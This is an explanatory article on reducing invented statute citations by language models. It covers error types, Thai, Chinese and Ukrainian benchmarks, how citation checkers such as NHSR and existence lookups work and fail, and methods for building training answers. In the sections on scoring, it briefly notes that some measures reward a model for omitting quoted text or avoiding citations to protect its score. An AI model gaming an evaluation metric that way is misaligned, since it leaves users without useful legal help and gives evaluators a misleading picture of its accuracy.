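# Fine-tuning language models to cite real statutes when they answer legal questions

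## How language models get statute citations wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often cite statutes when they answer legal questions. Some of these statutes do not exist. Others are real, but the model gives the wrong section number or misquotes the text. One way to reduce these errors is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples. The main alternative is to look up the statute text and give it to the model before it answers. Researchers have tested fine-tuning for this purpose mainly on Chinese, Thai, Ontario and Ukrainian law, and mostly on small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

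By 17 May 2026, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed 1,455 court cases involving AI-invented material in his online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. In one, decided in November 2025, a Canadian tribunal found that a lawyer had cited a statute that does not exist, the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". Appellate courts in the United States now punish unverified citations with fees, fines and referrals to the bar, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on missing legal authority.

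### What a statute citation contains

A provision is one numbered unit of a statute, called a section in some countries and an article in others. A citation identifies a provision by the law's name and the provision's number, and it may also specify a paragraph or include a quotation. Every citation refers to some version of the text, though few writers state which.

A reader relies on the statute's name, the provision number and any quoted text. The reader needs the name to know which statute to open, and the number to find the provision, because a large code can have over a thousand provisions, too many to leaf through. A reader who is given a quotation may argue from it without looking up the statute, so a misquotation can do damage even when the name and number are right.

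Which rule applies to a case depends on the version of the statute. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for Thai law, gives the example of a woman who died without a spouse, children or living parents. Her sister claimed an old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. Thailand's Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because section 77 quater of the Social Security Act reserved the money for other heirs. A later amendment added siblings to the line of heirs. A model that reads today's text will cite the correct law and section but still get the case wrong, because it needs the law in force, the version that applied on the date that matters to the question.

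### Five kinds of error

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the common mistakes in answers about Chinese law into five types. The examples are from the paper.

- The name of the law is wrong: the answer cites the "Air Protection Act" and means the Clean Air Act.
- The number is wrong: Section 302 where the rule stands in Section 303.
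- The provision is an invention, such as an "Article 15 on Data Privacy" in a law that has no such article.
- The provision is real but irrelevant, for instance a road-safety rule in an answer about inheritance.
- The advice contradicts the law: the model recommends something that the law prohibits.

A hallucinated citation is one to a law or provision that does not exist, or one whose name, number or quoted text is wrong. The first three types all fit this definition, whereas an irrelevant citation refers to a real provision and may even quote it perfectly. Hu and colleagues use a single measure for hallucinated citations, the Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate, which is the share of quoted statutes in a model's answers whose name, number and text are all correct.

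The types of error are harder to tell apart in real answers than in theory. The obvious test is an existence check, which looks up the cited provision in a list of real ones. The check finds no match for the "Air Protection Act", but that alone doesn't show whether the model garbled the name of a real law or made one up. If the model cites Section 302 instead of Section 303 and the law contains both, the wrong citation passes the check.

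*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese law for systems that search and reason in several steps, classifies invented sources, granularity errors and hierarchy errors separately. Its example of an invented provision is "Article 1300" of a Civil Code that has 1,260 articles. A granularity error cites the right article but the wrong paragraph or item within it. A hierarchy error confuses the rank of two sources.

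### How a citation comes about, and what can change it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, which *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) writes as Pr[xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁]. The probability of a whole citation is the product of these step probabilities. Suppose an answer has reached the words "under section". A number almost always follows them, so the model will almost certainly produce one. Which number it produces depends on how often the training text paired the topic with that section. The right number gets a high probability if the pairing was common, but if it was rare, the probability spreads over many plausible numbers and the model still produces one. The following tokens then have to fit that number, and no step checks the result against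 a statute book, so the model can give a wrong section a fluent and specific description.

Dahl and colleagues ran most of their tests with "temperature" set to zero, which makes a model always give the likeliest response. They still found hallucinations, so randomness is not the root of the problem. Without statute text in its prompt or a search tool, a model answers from memory.

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the tokens a model writes. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example pairs a question with a finished answer, and the model learns to reproduce that answer word by word, including the section number. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, so a developer can pair a real citation with a false one. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement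 learning, the model writes several answers to one question, a program scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. After any of these methods, the model still writes token by token, and it can only guess the section number of a provision that was not in its training data.

Adjusting billions of parameters takes a lot of memory, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model stores its parameters in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% of that. LoRA determines only which numbers can change, so developers can combine it with SFT, DPO or GRPO.

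Retrieval adds statute text to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. A search program finds the text in a database, and the model can then copy a section number from it instead of recalling one. In the version Hu and colleagues tested, the program fetched the three provisions that best matched the user's question. Akarajaradwong and colleagues instead gave each model a search tool that it could call many times or not at all. When the legislature amends a law, the operator of a retrieval system updates the database, whereas a model that answers from memory needs new training.

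Retrieval can still fail, because the search may return the wrong provisions or the model may misread the right ones. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools built on retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations.

### How common invented statutes are now

The first systematic figures come from 2024, when Dahl and colleagues asked four models direct questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases. The models hallucinated between 58% (ChatGPT 4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. These figures are now dated, since none of the four models is current, and they cover questions about cases rather than statutes.

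The most informative recent source on statute citations is the NitiBench+ leaderboard, which covered 33 models on 13 November 2026. Each model was tested on 500 items built from Thai court decisions in 17 areas of law, both from memory and with a tool that searches the law in force. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then looked up the cited sections in a collection of 106,041 Thai statute sections. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the collection did not contain the law, or contained the law but no such section. They excluded citations that could not be checked against the collection, such as those to ministerial regulations. The hallucination rates therefore measure only invented provisions, not misquotations or real sections that are irrelevant to the case.

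When they cite from memory, the strongest models rarely invent a section. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2% of the sections they cited. By contrast, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), invented 53.0%.

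The search tool changes the picture for most of the weaker models, as the table shows for nine of the 33.

| Model | Invented sections, from memory | Invented sections, with search tool | Searches per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.6 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 0.1% | 0.0% | 45.5 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% | 0.0% | 16.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% | 1.1% | 10.3 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% | 23.8% | 0.0 |
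| SEA-LION v4.8 30B-A3B | 24.4% | 0.1% | 4.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B | 37.6% | 0.7% | 5.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B | 44.3% | 0.5% | 2.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B-A3B | 53.0% | 6.7% | 2.9 |

With the search tool, all 13 proprietary models had a 0.0% rate of invented citations. Nemotron 3 Nano's rate fell from 44.3% to 0.5% with about three searches per item, but its answers were still poor, scoring 1.62 out of 10. A low rate of invented citations is therefore quite easy to achieve, provided the model searches.

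Three of the models with 8 billion parameters never called the search tool when it was available. OpenThaiGPT invented 23.8% of the sections it cited, Qwen3-8B 19.2% and THaLLE 11.3%. These are in effect rates from memory, even though they appear in the column for search. Typhoon-S, which searched on about one item in three, invented 6.8%, and Pathumma, which made 2.8 searches per item, invented 2.0%. Most of the fine-tuning research concerns models of about this size. They appeal partly because of their price. An answer from an 8-billion-parameter model cost around a tenth of a cent in NitiBench+, against $1.74 for Claude Fable 5.2. But price alone is a weak argument for them, since the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered for 2.4 cents and had a rate of 0.0% with the tool. A law firm has a better reason to care about these rates if it wants to run a small model on its own machines.

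Akarajaradwong and colleagues counted 19,815 hallucinated citations across all 33 models answering from memory. Of these, 16,209 (82%) name a law that is not in the statute book, and 3,606 cite a nonexistent section of a real law. The 82% isn't a reliable estimate for language models in general, because most of the invented laws come from Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and Nemotron 3 Nano. Those two also answered every item three times, while the proprietary models answered once, which may increase the two Nemotron models' share of the total. Some of the 16,209 may also be real laws under badly garbled names, as with the "Air Protection Act".

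A model with a rate of zero can still cite the wrong sections. With the search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 cited on average 88% of the sections the court relied on, but the court had relied on only 39% of the sections the model cited. The usual way to combine these two shares is citation F1, their harmonic mean. It compares a model's citations with the reference provisions, which are the ones a court or a benchmark's authors treat as right for the question. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best citation F1 on the leaderboard with the search tool, at 0.657.

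### A less tidy trend for court cases

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that newer models do not always hallucinate fewer citations. The study gave the same 92 requests to draft a US legal document to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Of the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced, the share that were hallucinated fell from about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the GPT-4o releases of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o release is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

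Liu and colleagues check citations to court decisions, not statutes. A US case citation gives the parties' names, the volume, the series of law reports and the first page. They treat a citation as hallucinated if no such case exists or if the names belong to a different case from the one at that page. Their test is stricter than the NitiBench+ check in one respect, because it rejects a real page number with the wrong parties, whereas the NitiBench+ check accepts the wrong section of a real Thai law as long as that section exists.

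Cases are probably also harder to remember than statutes. A country has a limited set of statutes, and lawyers cite the important sections repeatedly, while most court decisions are rarely cited. Dahl and colleagues found that models did better on prominent cases. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of over 500 later citations each, and that for GPT-4o the median fell as low as 105. Newer models also put more citations into each document. Obscure cases are harder to cite correctly, so a model that cites more of them can have a higher error rate even if its knowledge of the law has improved.

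Some studies count statutes and cases together. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 236 of 681 mentions (34.7%) of laws and precedents by OpenAI's o3 model were false when the prompt contained no worked examples. That figure cannot be split into statutes and cases, so it is of little use for comparison with studies that count them separately.

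The models also differ in age and type, which may well explain more of the gap than the difference between statutes and cases does. The ChatGPT series includes only free default models and ends about a year before the NitiBench+ leaderboard, where much newer paid models hold the top places. Testing GPT-5.1 on the Thai questions, or Claude Fable 5.1 on the 92 American drafting requests, would help to separate the two explanations, but neither study did this.

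## Checking that a cited provision exists and is quoted correctly

Fine-tuning a model to cite real law requires a program that can tell a correct citation from a false one. Developers use the program to clean training answers, to find the questions a model still gets wrong, or to compute rewards. Hu and colleagues use the Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate (NHSR) to choose training examples and to grade their finished models, so a flaw in the measure would affect both the training and the reported result. A later paper, *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), makes the authenticity of cited statutes one of the rewards in reinforcement learning.

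### From an answer to a verdict

A checker has to find the citations in an answer, put their names and numbers into a standard form, look them up, and compare any quoted text with the provision's actual text. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a mistake by the model.

The simplest way to find citations is a regular expression, a pattern that matches strings such as "Art. 625 of the Civil Code". Ovcharov (2026), in *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph*, used such patterns to extract 502 million citations from 100.7 million Ukrainian court decisions. The patterns recognise 18 abbreviations for Ukrainian legal codes and turn a phrase like "articles 3, 5, 7–9 and 12" into six citations. In a hand-checked sample of 200 decisions, every citation they extracted was correct, though this result doesn't measure how many citations they missed.

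Chatbots word their citations less predictably than courts do, so some checkers use a second language model to extract them. Hu and colleagues try regular expressions first and use GPT-4-turbo when those fail. The second model can also make mistakes. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reran its model whenever the output was malformed, which happened in fewer than 3% of cases.

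The next step is to normalise the citations, because the same provision can be written in many ways. For their citation scores, Akarajaradwong and colleagues convert Thai numerals to Arabic digits and remove paragraph markers. They then match the name of the law against a catalogue, using a fuzzy comparison that requires a similarity of at least 85 out of 100. A lower threshold would accept more garbled names but reject fewer harmless abbreviations. Because the paragraph markers are removed, the scorer cannot detect a citation to the right article but the wrong paragraph, which Zhou and colleagues count separately as a granularity error. *Bundesrecht* (2026), an open software library for German statutes, separates the law, the provision and the lower-level unit, so it can return the exact paragraph. Its developers tested the parser on 2,944 hand-annotated references.

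The checker then looks up the normalised citation in a list of real provisions. Some lists come from the text of the statutes, as in the Thai study, and others from citations in court decisions. Lawyers also cite general principles of law, such as legal certainty, that do not fit on a list. *From Judgments to Issues* gives each citation a standard identifier before checking it, but this does not work for these principles.

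A successful lookup shows only that the provision exists. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites Article 1062 of China's Civil Code as the rule on joint marital debts. The article exists but governs joint marital property, and the error shows up only when the answer is compared with the article's text.

It is not obvious how strict this comparison should be. *GRACE* (2026), a project that generates questions and answers about Canadian law, requires each quotation to occur in the source act. Its developers found that a search for one unbroken match would reject many valid quotations. The Nemotron model that wrote them often joined the opening words of a section to the one subparagraph that applied and left out everything between. They therefore sort quotations into six tiers:

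- Exact: the quotation matches a passage of the act character for character.
- Normalised: it matches once the checker ignores spacing and text formatting.
- Cleaned: it matches once the checker also ignores quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation.
- Assembled: it consists of separate fragments, and each of them occurs word for word in the act.
- Partial: at least half of the fragments occur in the act.
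- Unsupported: none of the above applies.

The developers delete any question with a quotation in the last two tiers. A quotation in the assembled tier can still mislead, because the words it leaves out may change the meaning. For example, it could join "a tenant may end the lease" to "by giving 60 days' notice" when the act has "if the landlord agrees" between them.

Human annotators can apply a more lenient rule. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* counted a quotation as a hallucination only if it contradicted the original. Under this rule, 14.8% of mentions of laws were hallucinations, compared with 66.9% of mentions of precedents.

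### The Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate

Hu and colleagues combine all these steps in one number. If a model's answers contain N statutes, then

NHSR = (1/N) · Σᵢ I(nameᵢ ∧ numberᵢ ∧ contentᵢ)

where the function I is 1 if the name, number and content of statute i are all correct, and 0 otherwise. A real provision with one wrong digit therefore counts the same as a complete invention. The appendix to their paper gives the computation in four steps:

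1. Extract each statute from the answer as a name, a number and a text.
2. Turn the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and do the same for every provision in a database of real statutes. The embeddings come from a Chinese language model called SimBERT.
3. Select the real provision whose embedding is most similar.
4. Compare the two by fixed rules. The citation passes if the model's text contains the real text, the numbers are equal, and the name is on a list of accepted names for that law.

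The search uses the quoted text rather than the section number, so it can catch a wrong number that passes an existence check. If a model quotes Section 303 but labels it Section 302, the search finds Section 303, the numbers don't match, and the citation fails. But if two laws contain almost the same sentence, the search may return the wrong one and cause a correct citation to fail.

The calculation excludes citations without any text, because the extraction prompt instructs GPT-4-turbo to ignore a statute if the answer gives only its name and number. A bare reference to the nonexistent Article 1300 of China's Civil Code therefore does not lower a model's score. *HalluHard* (2026), a multi-turn hallucination benchmark, has the same gap, because its extraction prompt skips legal references without a description.

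Paraphrases count as failures. The model's text has to contain the real text, so an accurate summary scores no better than an invented provision. Read literally, the rule also fails a model that quotes only the relevant sentence of a long article, and it passes one that quotes the whole article and then adds a sentence of its own. The exact-text requirement probably explains part of the very low scores of general-purpose models, such as 16.0% for GPT-4o and 0.8% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's score therefore doesn't show that it invents 99% of the statutes it cites.

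Hu and colleagues describe the comparison in two ways. In the main text, the checker compares each statute with the reference provisions for the question, so a real but irrelevant provision fails. That provision would pass under the appendix's description, in which the checker compares each statute with the nearest provision in the whole database. The appendix is more likely to match what they ran. They justify a separate relevance score by saying that a statute can be free of hallucination and still have little to do with the question, and this justification would make no sense under the main-text rule.

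To validate the measure, three lawyers judged whether the statute was hallucinated in each of 100 answers sampled at random from various models. NHSR agreed with the majority of the lawyers in 98% of cases. This is a good result, though with only 100 answers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 99%. High agreement was also easier to reach because most statutes in the study failed. No model had an NHSR above 39%, so a checker that rejected everything would probably have agreed with the lawyers more often than not. The 98% figure also doesn't show whether lawyers consider accurate paraphrases hallucinated, since either they rejected these too or the sample contained few of them.

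### One answer, several scores

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A tenant asks how to end a lease, and the reference provisions are Sections 10 and 12 of a Tenancy Act. The model's answer cites four sections:

| Citation in the answer | Existence check | NHSR, appendix rule | NHSR, main-text rule | Reference provision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Section 10, quoted in full | pass | pass | pass | yes |
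| (b) Section 12, paraphrased correctly | pass | fail | fail | yes |
| (c) Section 99, which does not exist, with no text | fail | skipped | skipped | no |
| (d) Section 40 on parking spaces, quoted in full | pass | pass | fail | no |
| **Score** | **3/4** | **2/3** | **1/3** | **citation F1 = 0.67** |

Two of the four sections the answer cites are reference provisions, so precision is 0.5. The answer cites both reference provisions, so recall is 1. Citation F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. If the scorer discards citations that match nothing on its list, it drops Section 99, which raises precision to 2/3 and F1 to 0.80.

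The hallucination rate of this answer is 25%, 33% or 67%, depending on the checker. The choice of checker matters even more when the score guides training. An existence check does not penalize a model for citing the parking rule. NHSR encourages it to recite whole provisions, and to leave out the text whenever it is unsure. Citation F1 gives a perfect quotation and a bad paraphrase the same score because it measures only which provisions the answer cites.

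Citation F1 also depends on how complete the reference list is, because a provision can be useful to the reader even if the court never mentioned it. Before computing the score, Akarajaradwong and colleagues remove sections that the court cited only as background, so that citing them doesn't affect a model's score. In answers that cited all of the court's sections and at least as many others, 78% of the additional sections came from the same act as one of the court's. Low precision is thus often a sign of citing too broadly rather than citing the wrong law.

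Answers with a good citation F1 tend to score higher. Among answers written with the search tool, those with an F1 of at least 0.75 scored 2.3 points higher on the ten-point bar exam scale than answers by the same model that cited none of the court's sections. But citations explained only 13% of the differences in score between a model's answers.

### A hallucination rate that depended on the list

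*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) examines how much an incomplete list can distort an existence check. Ovcharov asked each of four commercial models 100 questions from seven fields of Ukrainian law and instructed them to cite specific articles. A program extracted the citations from the 400 answers and looked them up in a citation graph, a network that links court decisions to the articles they cite. An article counted as real if at least one decision in the graph cited it. An answer's score, which Ovcharov calls citation grounding, is the share of its citations that the graph contains, and a model's score is the average over its answers.

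Ovcharov checked the same answers against two versions of the graph, using the same extraction program and formula. The sparse one, from May 2026, held about 467,000 citation records. The dense one, built from the same court register ten weeks later, held 331 million records from 58.5 million decisions.

| Model | Score, sparse graph | Score, dense graph | Citations | Found in sparse graph | Found in dense graph |
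|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 0.997 | 483 | 354 | 482 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 0.998 | 424 | 334 | 423 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 0.999 | 386 | 299 | 385 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 0.989 | 361 | 281 | 360 |

The models hallucinated 15% to 21% of their citations when judged by the sparse graph, but only 0.1% to 1.1% when judged by the dense graph. Ovcharov published the sparse results in an earlier version of the paper and now rejects them. They had looked credible partly because they were close to the published rates for commercial legal research tools. In the earlier version, Ovcharov also described the graph as containing 502 million links, which was the total from the extraction project, although the evaluation used a table about a thousandth of that size.

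Probability explains the shift. Suppose courts have cited an article k times, and each citation has a probability p of ending up in the graph. The probability that all k are missing is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the article appears in the graph with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The sparse graph had about 0.14% as many records as the dense one, which makes p about 0.0014. An article cited 100 times then has a 13% chance of appearing, one cited 1,000 times has a 75% chance, and one cited 10,000 times is almost certain to appear.

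Courts cite some articles far more often than others. In the extraction project, Ovcharov found the Criminal Code's article on theft in 3.3 million decisions, while other valid articles rarely appear. A small sample of decisions therefore misses the obscure articles, and a model that correctly cited one of them lost points.

To test this explanation, Ovcharov drew random samples of different sizes from the dense graph and scored the same answers against each. A sample the size of the sparse graph predicted the four original scores with an average error of 0.018. All four models came within 0.05 of their final scores at about 9.6 million records, and within 0.02 at 54 million. These thresholds hold only for this corpus and only if records go missing at random, but a real collection may proceed court by court or year by year. The sparse graph lacked whole blocks of law, such as Articles 461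 to 466 of the Customs Code, which cover customs offences.

### What "not found" can mean

Ovcharov also checked 54 of the citations rejected by the sparse graph against a separate register of legislation, which contains the text of the statutes and does not depend on what courts cite. All 54 were real articles, but they are not direct evidence about the four models in the main comparison because they came from a fifth system, LEX Chat. This system retrieves court decisions before it answers, and Ovcharov left it out of the main comparison because its search index draws on the same decisions as the graph, which gives it an unfair advantage. However, all five systems together cited 1,108 distinct provisions of the codes, and the dense graph contains 1,104 of them, so nearly all of the other four models' rejected citations must have been real as well.

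The remaining four provisions had different explanations:

- Article 393 of the Housing Code is a fabrication, since the code ends at Article 193.
- Article 1522 of the Civil Code is also a fabrication, since that code ends at Article 1308.
- Article 210 of the Labour Code is real and in force, but no decision in the graph cites it.
- Article 261 of the Labour Code remains unresolved. The code runs to Article 265, yet the register has no version of Article 261, past or present, or of its neighbours 262 and 264. This is what a repeal would look like, but the register may also be incomplete.

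A lookup fails in the same way whether the model invented the provision, the legislature repealed it, or nobody ever added it to the list. These cases call for different responses because a repealed provision, unlike an invented one, may be correct to cite in an old dispute.

A list that includes old versions of the law can help distinguish some repealed provisions from invented ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues use a Thai corpus of 394,943 dated texts, including earlier versions of sections, so they can identify many provisions that no longer apply. If the corpus has the name of a repealed law but not its text, they leave citations to that law out of the count. This avoids counting real provisions as invented, but it also misses any invented provisions among the excluded citations.

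Extraction errors and fragments of text can also add nonexistent provisions to a list, which makes citations to them look real. The articles of Ukraine's Constitution are numbered 1 to 161, but the dense graph has 356 entries for them, some with numbers outside that range. Another reason to think that 0.1% to 1.1% is too low is that Ovcharov extracted only citations to the Constitution and 16 codes, so a model could invent an entire law without affecting its score. In the Thai study, most hallucinated citations were to invented laws.

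### Answers that cite nothing

Every measure needs a rule for answers without citations, and the rule can change the result considerably. Such an answer scores a perfect 1 under Ovcharov's definition, but the published averages exclude these answers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues give an answer without citations a citation F1 of 0. NHSR is undefined for a single answer that cites no statutes, because N is 0.

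LEX Chat produced no recognisable citation on 21 of the 100 questions, compared with 6 to 9 for the other models. Its score on the sparse graph was 0.873 with those answers excluded. Counting each of them as 1 would raise the score to 0.90, and counting each as 0 would lower it to 0.69. Some of the 21 answers may have cited a law that the extraction program did not recognise.

An evaluation should neither always reward nor always penalize answers without citations. A model that avoids citations to protect its score is of little use to a lawyer, but sometimes there is nothing to cite. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi data protection law and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, includes trap questions whose correct answer is that no such provision exists. Giving that answer a score of 0 for citing nothing would penalize a correct response.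 A fair evaluation should at least report how many answers contained no citation.

### Whether existence checks can rank models

The four models ranked differently on the two graphs. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first on the sparse graph and third on the dense one, while Nova Pro moved from third to first. Ovcharov resampled the 100 questions 5,000 times to test whether these differences were reliable. No two models differed significantly at the 95% level on either graph, or at any of the intermediate sizes tested.

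The counts in the table show that each model's dense score reflects only one failure, a citation that the graph did not contain. The scores differ mainly because Ovcharov averages over answers, so a missing citation lowers the score more in an answer with few others. Nova Lite's 0.989 is what one would expect if its missing citation was the only one in that answer, which would leave 90 of 91 answers perfect.

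The averaging method also changes the ranking on the sparse graph. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest average per answer, but it comes last when all citations are pooled, with 73% found compared with 77% to 79% for the other three models. A few long answers citing many obscure articles would produce this pattern.

An existence check can separate a model that often makes up law from one that seldom does, but it cannot rank models that all score close to 100%. Ovcharov's conclusion that no graph is both complete enough to trust and able to distinguish between models is too strong as a general claim. Ovcharov tested only four models, all of which rarely invent article numbers, and did not count invented laws. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found rates from 0% to 53% for models answering from memory. Differences that large can't be due to gaps in the list, since it contained every one of the thousands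 of sections that the best model cited.

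## Building training answers that cite real provisions

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns any false section numbers in its training answers. Developers therefore need thousands of questions whose answers cite the right provisions, but ordinary legal question sets rarely contain them. Hu and colleagues took questions from CAIL2018, a public Chinese dataset, and found that its answers were uninformative and cited no relevant statutes. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026), a report on a Chinese legal model, also describes public question sets as uneven in quality.

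One approach is to keep only the answers that cite a law. *TUSI* (2026), a benchmark for Persian legal questions, did this with lawyers' answers and then used an AI agent to link each answer to specific articles of law. This preserves the citations lawyers chose but loses every question they answered without naming a law.

Another remedy is to have a strong model write new answers. According to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), general models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote most of the supervised fine-tuning data for legal models. But a strong model may also invent statutes, as Hu and colleagues warn of GPT-4-turbo, and the model trained on its answers would then learn the invented statutes.

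Having lawyers check every answer is slow. Hu and colleagues' test set of 1,988 questions took lawyers more than 200 hours, or about six minutes per question. At that rate, their 16,032 training examples would have taken over 1,600 hours. They automated the work instead, with one method that starts from a question and another that starts from a provision.

### Starting from a question

The first method produced 12,149 examples. Suppose a tenant asks: "I moved out four months ago and my landlord still has my deposit. What can I do?" With an invented Tenancy Act, the steps look like this:

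1. GPT-4-turbo drafts an answer without any statute text. It writes that Section 27 of the Rental Housing Act gives a landlord 30 days to return a deposit. No such act exists.
2. The statute's name, number and text are extracted from the draft.
3. A search program compares the extracted text with a database of real statutes and returns the provision closest in meaning. Here it returns Section 31 of the Tenancy Act, which gives the landlord 60 days.
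4. GPT-4-turbo receives Section 31 and revises its answer. The new version cites the right act and section, and it also corrects the deadline.

The method works only if a false citation has roughly the right content. Hu and colleagues think that models seldom reproduce a statute without errors but usually stay close to its meaning. The draft may also be a better search query than the tenant's question, because an invented provision uses the vocabulary of real ones.

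The search can also return the wrong provision, because it compares the drafted statute with real statutes and not with the question. Suppose Section 58 of the Tenancy Act gives landlords of business premises 30 days to return a deposit. If the draft also says 30 days, Section 58 could be the closest match. The revised answer would then quote a real provision perfectly but give a residential tenant the wrong deadline. This error would be harder to catch than the invented statute, because it would pass both an existence check and the appendix version of NHSR, which uses the same kind of search.

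### Starting from a provision

Questions from the public don't cover every provision, so Hu and colleagues generated another 3,883 examples by starting from the provisions. They gave GPT-4-turbo a provision and told it to act as a law professor and write questions that the provision can answer. They also told it to use concrete situations and varied voices, such as an upset first person, a neutral first person and colloquial speech. GPT-4-turbo then answered each question with the provision included in its prompt.

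Suppose Section 40 of the Tenancy Act forbids landlords from renting out a tenant's parking space during the lease. The generated question might be, "I came home last night and there was a stranger's car in my spot! My landlord says he rented it out because I'm away so much. Can he do that?" The answer would be no, with a citation to Section 40. The section number is very likely to be right because the model can copy it from the prompt.

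Hu and colleagues prompt GPT-4-turbo to add other relevant information when the provision doesn't fully answer the question. The model could then cite a second statute from memory, and they describe no check on what it adds.

Questions that start from a provision can also be too easy. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, compared two ways of writing them for German law. Section 857 of the German Civil Code says that possession passes to the heir. From this, a simple prompt produced the question of which provision governs the inheritability of possession, with "§ 857" as the answer. Few clients would ask that. A second set of prompts produced questions at four levels:

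- Level 1 asks what the provision says, for example what happens to a person's possession after death.
- Level 2 sounds like a client, and the prompt forbids any mention of the law or section. A sole heir asks whether he must wait for court proceedings before he has access to his brother's belongings.
- Level 3 describes a dispute. An acquaintance takes valuables from a dead tenant's flat and argues that the heir, who has not arrived yet, doesn't possess them.
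- Level 4 needs several provisions at once, such as § 857 together with the rules on seizing a spouse's property and on dividing gains in a divorce.

Levels 2 and 3 are closest to real use because the questions are in everyday words and the model has to supply the section number itself.

Bashir and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each set and tested it on 715 open questions about the Civil Code, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The model answered 39.2% of the questions correctly before training, 37.6% after training on the simple set and 59.2% after training on the graded set. A reviewing model had filtered the graded set but not the simple one, so the gain may come from the filter as well as from the harder questions.

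### How often the replacement is right

Hu and colleagues tested their search step on 100 difficult questions, chosen because existing models could not cite all the statutes correctly. They had three models answer the questions, replaced the statutes in each answer with the nearest real ones, and asked three lawyers to judge whether the replacements were correct. They were correct for 84% of the answers by GPT-4o, 74% by Llama 3.1 405B and 83% by GLM4 Chat 9B. (The first model is GPT-4-turbo in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its results table.) On average, about one answer in five ended up with a real but incorrect statute.

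The finished training data was much better. Three lawyers reviewed a random sample of 100 examples and marked an example as low quality if it cited incorrect provisions, gave unhelpful advice or could not be applied in practice. Less than 4% of the sample was low quality.

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The first test was an extreme case in which every citation needed correcting, whereas GPT-4-turbo gets some right in its first draft. The real procedure also asks a model whether the drafted statute is relevant to the question before replacing it. The revision step, which the first test left out, probably helps too, because GPT-4-turbo may notice that a statute does not fit.

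This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If 16% of replacements are wrong and no later step catches them, the low-quality share stays below 4% only if fewer than a quarter of the examples needed a replacement. Hu and colleagues do not report how many did. As they describe it, the relevance check covers the statute in the draft but not its replacement, so it would not stop the error with Section 58. The sample is also small. If three of the 100 examples were bad, the true rate could still be 8%, or almost 1,300 bad examples in the full set.

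A developer who repeated this work today would have fewer invented citations to correct, since the best models in the Thai tests by Akarajaradwong and colleagues almost never invented a section. But searching for the nearest real text would not correct a citation to a real section that doesn't fit the case.

### Deciding whether a provision fits

The Thai training set WangchanX-Legal-ThaiCCL-RAG uses legal experts to decide which provisions are relevant to a question. Akarajaradwong and colleagues published it in 2025 with NitiBench, the predecessor of NitiBench+. It covers 35 financial laws, including the Civil and Commercial Code. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote questions from each section, and a search program found five more sections that might be relevant. Legal experts then marked which of the six sections were relevant. A language model wrote an answer from the marked sections, and another expert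 accepted, corrected or rejected it.

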